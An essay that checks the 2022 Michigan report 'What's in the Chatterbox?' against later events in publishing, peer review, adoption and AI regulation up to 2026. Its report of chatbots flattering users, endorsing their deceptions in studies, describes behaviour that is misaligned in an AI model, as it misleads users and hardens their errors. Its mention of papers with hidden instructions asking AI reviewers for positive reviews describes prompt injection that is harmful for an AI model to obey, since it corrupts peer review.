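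Document examination is still a poor model for detecting AI text. A typed page carries physical traces of the typewriter that produced it, whereas AI text is only words, which anyone can retype or edit. Developers can add a watermark by making the model favor certain words in a hidden pattern, as Google does with Gemini, but heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and a cheater can choose a model without a watermark. Even with a perfect detector, teachers would still have to decide how much AI help to allow.

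### Shared realities

For decades most Americans who watched the evening news chose among three networks with similar priorities. CNN began broadcasting news all day in 1980, and Fox News and MSNBC followed in 1996. Channels came to serve different political audiences, often by covering different issues. Okerlund and colleagues expect language models to divide people further than cable news did, because every user can get a version of the news that fits their own interests and values. They add that developers will have an incentive to make the generated text as attention-grabbing as possible.

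Chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to resolve it. They also rated the flattering answers as better, which gives developers the kind of incentive the report describes.

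Chatbots can also change people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in 2025. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added very little. This weakens the report's argument, which relies on tailored text.

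Tailored answers can even weaken false beliefs. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 then produced counterarguments to each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had instructed the model to correct people, and few believers will ask a chatbot to do that.

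The comparison with cable news also leaves out how few models there are. A conservative and a liberal who would never watch the same channel may well use the same chatbot. "What's in the Chatterbox?" warns developers that language models are "universalizing" and flatten differences, which is hard to reconcile with a prediction that they will give everyone a separate reality. Flattery is a real danger, but the experiments measure individual conversations, and nobody has shown that chatbots have made society as a whole more divided.

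### Publishers

The report's case study of science starts with publishers such as Elsevier, which own most of the recent research articles. Okerlund and colleagues expect these publishers to build their own language models and bundle them with journal subscriptions. They think publishers are less likely to sell their texts to technology companies, because this would make the texts "essentially available to everyone".

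Publishers have both built AI tools and licensed their text to AI developers. In January 2024 Elsevier launched Scopus AI, which answers questions using the abstracts in its Scopus database. It runs on a model from OpenAI rather than a large model trained by Elsevier. Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024, and Wiley earned about $40 million from AI licensing in its 2025 financial year. The Michigan team seems to have misjudged what AI developers get when they license articles. A model trained on an article does not normally reproduce it in full, so universities still need their subscriptions and publishers can sell the same text to both.

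### Peer review

Before a journal accepts a paper, other experts review it. The report predicts that editors will turn to language models for reviews because reviewers are hard to find. It also predicts that the models will be rigid and slow to recognize new ideas because they are trained on old texts.

Reviewers started using language models before most editors did. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had written or heavily altered 6.5% to 16.9% of the text of reviews at several AI conferences. The detection company Pangram estimated that 21% of reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, one of those conferences, were fully AI-written. Some funders object to this use. Binz, Alaniz and colleagues note in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) that the US National Institutes of Health bans language models from peer review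 to keep manuscripts confidential. They also cite a survey in which 57.4% of researchers found GPT-4's feedback on their own papers helpful or very helpful.

AI-assisted reviews have so far been more lenient than conservative. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2024 and found that AI-assisted ones tended to give higher scores. This does not show that models can recognize original ideas, since a reviewer who scores every paper highly will also score the original ones highly. Authors have also learned to exploit the models. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, some asking for a positive review. Okerlund and colleagues came close to predicting this when they compared machine review to standardized tests, which lead schools to teach to the test.

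### More papers, and weaker ones

The report also predicts a surge of articles about correlations found in large datasets, many of them spurious. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues found such a surge in papers that used NHANES, a US health survey that anyone can download, to link a single factor to a disease. About four of these papers appeared each year until 2021, but 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The team rechecked 28 papers on depression, correcting for the links that appear by chance when many factors are tested, and only 13 of the results held up. They suspected that AI was helping people produce the papers but could not prove it, and the rise began in 2022, most of which preceded ChatGPT's release.

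arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, has had a similar problem across many fields. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope", as arXiv explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). On October 1 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, so a few prolific submitters can't be the whole explanation. The prediction of more papers was clearly right. The evidence that they are weaker is mainly the moderators' judgment, and some of the growth must come from good research that AI has made faster.

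### Citations and English

Okerlund and colleagues expect scientists to cite less because they will treat models' answers as general knowledge. If models learn to give references, the team expects them to favor papers that are already famous. In a paper by Binz and colleagues, Emily Bender and two co-authors object that a model asked for a literature review writes the claim first and then predicts which citations might go with it.

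The best evidence on how scientists behave suggests the opposite. In 2025 Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied about two million papers on arXiv and two other servers, using a detector to identify authors who had started writing with language models. These authors cited a wider range of work than before, including more books and less-cited papers.

The same study supports the report's prediction that language models would help scientists write in English. Authors' output rose after they adopted the models. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43% to 89% depending on the server. Some of them may have adopted the models because they already had more to write up. The study also found that polished prose had stopped being a sign of good research, which made the fluency these researchers gained less valuable.

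The report predicts that this help will strengthen English as the language of science, and with it the influence of the US and Britain. The first prediction is plausible, since a researcher who can easily publish in English has less reason to publish in another language. But the use of English in science is now less closely tied to the influence of those two countries. In 2023 China overtook the United States in the Nature Index, a count of articles in leading journals, most of which are in English.

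### Replicating the past

The report tells developers, "Since LLMs are conservative, they replicate the past." Many scientists were still cautious in 2025, when Zhang, Khan and colleagues wrote in *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* that AI's impact on fundamental science had been limited. The mathematician Terence Tao was more optimistic. According to Binz and colleagues, he expected in 2023 that the AI of 2026, combined with tools such as proof checkers, would be a "trustworthy co-author".

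In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without knowing whether it made complete mathematical sense, and no text in any corpus contained the answer. The proof shows that the theory's pure form, without matter, is well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a famous prize problem. A computer checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November.

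The report's description was more accurate for the models of 2022, which learned mainly by predicting existing text. Developers have since also trained models by rewarding correct solutions to problems, and a proof checker rejects a wrong argument even if it closely resembles older ones. A model can therefore try many ideas and keep one that nobody has written down. Peer review has no such checker for originality or importance, so the report's warning about conservative reviewers may still hold.

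The proof also partly supported the report's concern that scientists would lose credit for their work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the committee that accepted the proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human research the proof relies on.

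## Adoption, regulation and the reception after ChatGPT

Okerlund and colleagues also predicted that companies would win acceptance for language models by presenting them as empowering and adaptable, and by quickly tying them to trusted institutions such as the police. They expected the companies to blame users for the models' mistakes and to escape "real public or policy scrutiny" unless there was a catastrophe.

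Most of the reasoning comes from three cases. In 2005 Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded One Laptop per Child, which aimed to give children in poor countries laptops costing about $200. Negroponte said he could think of no better way to eliminate poverty. Many of the laptops broke or sat unused, and when the developers admitted this at all, they blamed a lack of local support.

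American farmers resisted early cars, calling them "devil wagons" because they scared livestock. Some farmers then discovered that a car's engine could also shell corn and help shear sheep, and manufacturers changed their designs and advertising to suit these uses.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the report's main example of shifting blame. When one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing blamed the pilots rather than MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down. Governments around the world grounded the plane only after a second crash, in Ethiopia the following March, brought the death toll to 346.

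### How ChatGPT spread

People needed much less persuasion to use ChatGPT than the team expected. OpenAI released it on a free website in November 2022 and let people work out what to use it for. It had 100 million users two months later, according to *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*.

Some institutions restricted ChatGPT at first. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned it in December 2022 because users were posting so many wrong but convincing answers (Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden, 2023, *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*). New York City's public schools blocked it in January 2023 and lifted the block in May.

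Deals with trusted institutions came after ChatGPT was already popular. In 2024 Axon, which makes police body cameras, began selling software that uses an OpenAI model to draft police reports from the recordings. In 2025 California State University bought ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students, and OpenAI offered it to US federal agencies for $1 each for a year. The Michigan team was right that developers would seek out such customers, but by then OpenAI hardly needed their endorsement.

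The comparison with cars is the stronger one. OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customized versions of ChatGPT, opened in January 2024 with more than three million of them, according to LIMSWiki. Users had built these for their own purposes, much as the farmers had adapted their cars. One Laptop per Child is a good example of how developers talk about a technology, but a poor example of how one becomes popular, because governments and schools wanted fewer laptops than Negroponte had hoped.

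### Blame and scrutiny

Some developers did blame users. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, and soon withdrew the public demo after people got it to produce falsehoods and racism. According to Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing" Galactica.

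A more serious case began in August 2025, when the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in court that his "misuse" of the product had contributed to his death, but by then it had introduced parental controls. OpenAI has never hidden that ChatGPT makes errors, and it displays a notice below the chat box advising users to check important information. It has been more honest about its product's flaws than Boeing was, though it still leaves the checking to users.

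Regulators and legislators began scrutinizing large language models without a catastrophe to prompt them. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. That May, US senators questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from the company. In Britain, a House of Lords committee questioned witnesses in November for an inquiry into what needed to happen within one to three years (UK Parliament, *Large language models*). The committee published its findings the next February, along with a summary, *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (UK Parliament, 2024).

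Individual deaths then led to stricter rules, much as the crashes had for Boeing. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, cited the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The team was wrong to think that lawmakers would pay attention only after a disaster.

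### The recommendations

"What's in the Chatterbox?" makes 12 policy recommendations. The most ambitious is that the US government, perhaps through the FTC, should evaluate and approve language models. Regulators would judge how developers built the corpus and how diverse it was, how accurate the model was about marginalized communities, and how well it protected data. Developers would open their corpora to regulators for periodic testing and label all text their models generated. Users could file public complaints, and developers would have to explain in writing how they had dealt with each one. A standards body would also publish evaluations of the models every year.

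Apps would face separate rules, strictest where mistakes do the most harm, as in criminal justice and medical care. Government apps could never collect information that identifies a person. The team also wanted a comprehensive federal privacy law, clear rules on the copyright status of AI-generated works, and a "Chief Human Rights in Tech" officer at agencies that regulate or use the models.

The report's remaining recommendations address wider effects. Environmental assessments of new data centers would cover effects on local utility prices, marginalized neighbors and the climate, as well as human rights in mining. Workplace safety inspectors would examine psychological risks from AI, and governments would agree on global labor standards for technology work. The report proposes retraining, a guaranteed basic income and universal health care for people who lose their jobs. The National Science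 Foundation, which funds much of US academic research, would pay for models and corpora designed with marginalized communities. The report neither ranks these proposals nor estimates their cost, although a basic income would cost far more than most of the others.

A voluntary code of conduct calls for developers to publish their corpora, let authors opt out, maintain old models as well as build new ones, and design each model for a specific purpose. Contrary to the last point, the industry's most popular products are general-purpose chatbots. The report advises scientists to describe the corpus and algorithm behind any text analysis they publish, and journals not to rely completely on models for peer review. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) supports the advice to scientists, arguing that closed models are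 generally ill-suited to science because missing information about how companies build and run them makes it harder to draw reliable conclusions.

### The rules in December 2026

The report said in April 2022, "No laws, anywhere in the world, specifically cover LLMs." This was fair, but the report was wrong to say that no country systematically regulated algorithms. China's rules for recommendation algorithms had taken effect on March 1. They covered algorithms that generate content and required many companies to register their algorithms with the government.

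The table shows the closest rule now in force for each of the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Nearest rule in force | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval of models | China: security assessment and registration before public launch | No equivalent US law |
| Corpora open to regulators | EU: public summary of training data, and more detail if regulators ask | Routine testing of corpora |
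| Stricter rules for riskier apps | EU: bans on a few uses, such as social scoring | Most rules for high-risk uses, delayed to December 2027 |
| Yearly public evaluations | California: large developers publish their own risk assessments | An independent evaluator, and tests for bias |
| Labels on output | China: visible and hidden labels. EU: machine-readable marks | A US rule for text, which California's labeling law leaves out |
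| Public complaints | California: anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state | Publication of the complaints |
| Privacy law | EU: general privacy law. US: laws in about 20 states | A comprehensive US federal law |
| Copyright rules | US: protection only for the human contribution | A clear line for how much human work is enough |
| Data center assessments | EU: larger centers report energy and water use | Effects on neighbors' bills and on mining |
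| Help for workers | EU: ban on most emotion recognition at work | US rules on psychological risk, and a basic income |
| Public research funding | US: NSF grant for open scientific models | Priority for marginalized communities |

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and summarize their training data, though developers of older models have until 2027. Developers must also test the most powerful models for safety. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers. In May 2026 negotiators for the EU's parliament and member governments agreed to a 16-month delay for most rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing.

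China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must assess the services' security and register them, which in practice works like a license. China still has no general AI law, but its economic planning agency said in November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

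California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits will be closer to the outside evaluations the Michigan team wanted than anything now in force in the US. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so some of these rules may end up in court.

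The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *What's in the Chatterbox?* had suggested the FTC as a regulator, but the agency is using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices. That power allows it to punish a company for misleading customers, but not to make a company seek approval for a model.

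Of the report's recommendations, the one for the US Copyright Office has come closest to being met in the US. In January 2025 the office concluded that a person who only writes prompts generally does not control the result enough to be its author. That month it registered an AI-generated image because a person had selected and arranged its parts. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from Stephen Thaler, who wanted copyright for a picture he said a machine had made on its own.

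The state laws on powerful models mostly address a different danger from the one that worried the Michigan team. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its examples include help with biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control, neither of which the report discussed. The law does not address whether a corpus represents poor or Black Americans.

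Federal policy has moved away from some of the report's other recommendations. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers. That August the NSF announced $75 million for open AI models that scientists can inspect, with another $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia. The project resembles the model the report recommended for scientists. But in April the agency had begun canceling grants for research on diversity and misinformation, although the report had recommended more research on fairness.

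### Should governments approve models before release?

In May 2023, Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most powerful models, a proposal close to the report's main recommendation. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Congress has not given any agency the power to license models.

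In practice, it is hard to decide what tests a model should have to pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a particular disease after trials with a measurable result, but a language model has no single use. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found that approval fits AI poorly in several ways, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about its harms. They thought that better testing and experience with other AI rules could make approval more workable. The Michigan report proposes judging a corpus by its diversity but doesn't say how much diversity is enough.

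Regulating only the apps has an advantage, since a medical app, for example, can have a clear test. But an app developer can't inspect or repair a model that belongs to someone else, and a flaw in one model can spread to thousands of apps, which is the best argument for having some rules for the models themselves.

Requiring approval could also protect the large companies that the report wanted to restrain. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry further and be hard to enforce as training became cheaper. Under the report's proposal, the volunteers who built GPT-J would apparently have needed the same approval as OpenAI. Recent laws avoid this by exempting smaller developers. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. An exemption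 based on size makes sense for catastrophic risks, but a small model that screens job applicants can be as biased as a large one.

The political risk is harder to address. An agency that can reject a model because of its corpus can also influence what the model tells people. In China, companies must show that their models respect "core socialist values". In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were free of "ideological biases", and listed diversity, equity and inclusion as one of them. If the report's system had existed, the same administration would have been judging the diversity of every corpus. Narrow criteria, published tests and appeals to a court would reduce this danger, but "diversity of the corpus" is a broad criterion.

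The report's Boeing case shows the risk of relying on regulatory approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX before either crash. The report says Boeing installed MCAS "without alerting regulators", but the FAA knew that the software existed. According to the US Justice Department, two Boeing pilots had deceived the agency about when MCAS could switch on. Approval is only as reliable as the information regulators receive, so the proposal to let them inspect and test corpora is more convincing than the proposal for approval itself, and would be much easier to adopt on its own.

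### Reception

The day after the report came out, *Nature* published an interview with Shobita Parthasarathy, which *Scientific American* reprinted as *How Language-Generation AIs Could Transform Science*. Parthasarathy had originally thought language models could empower the public, but had come to worry that simplified summaries would weaken trust in science. Parthasarathy said that some researchers would use the models to fake papers but that most scientists could still agree on rules for using them, and was surprised at how "credulous" some sociologists had been about the models.

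Trade publications reported the findings without challenging them. MultiLingual's *How should large language models be regulated?* summarized the report for the translation industry and repeated the executive summary's water figure without saying that the figure was for a single data center. The Publication Plan's *Language-generating AI in science* described the report to medical writers in October 2022, relying heavily on the *Nature* interview.

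ChatGPT drew much more attention to large language models than to the report. In February 2023, Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden quoted Parthasarathy in *Nature* on the danger that chatbots would absorb ideas such as the superiority of particular cultures, but their article did not mention the report. The university publicized the quotation in the Ford School's *Parthasarathy weighs in on implications of ChatGPT* (2023). The *Nature* article also quoted Lilian Edwards, a specialist in internet law at Newcastle University, who took a different view of regulation and said there was already "loads of law out there" that mostly needed applying. Edwards was not responding to the Michigan team, but the FTC's use of its existing powers fits her view better than theirs.

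The report has received very little independent criticism, and nobody seems to have published a detailed review of its method or a test of its predictions. Scholars have also given it far less attention than "Stochastic Parrots", which thousands of later papers cite. One reason may be that the report described GPT-3 and its paid access for app developers, which looked dated once anyone could use ChatGPT.

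No known public document shows that the report influenced any of the laws in the table. Similarities between the report and the laws are weak evidence of influence, because many groups were proposing such ideas at the time. EU governments were already discussing an article on general-purpose AI in November 2021, five months before the report appeared.

Parthasarathy continued to argue for regulation. In a statement published for the university a year after ChatGPT's release (McAlpine and Wadley, 2023, *Parthasarathy comments on one year of ChatGPT*), Parthasarathy warned against treating AI as either "an asteroid coming to destroy us all" or a magic wand, and welcomed the steps taken by union leaders, the Biden administration and the EU, but said much more was needed. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.
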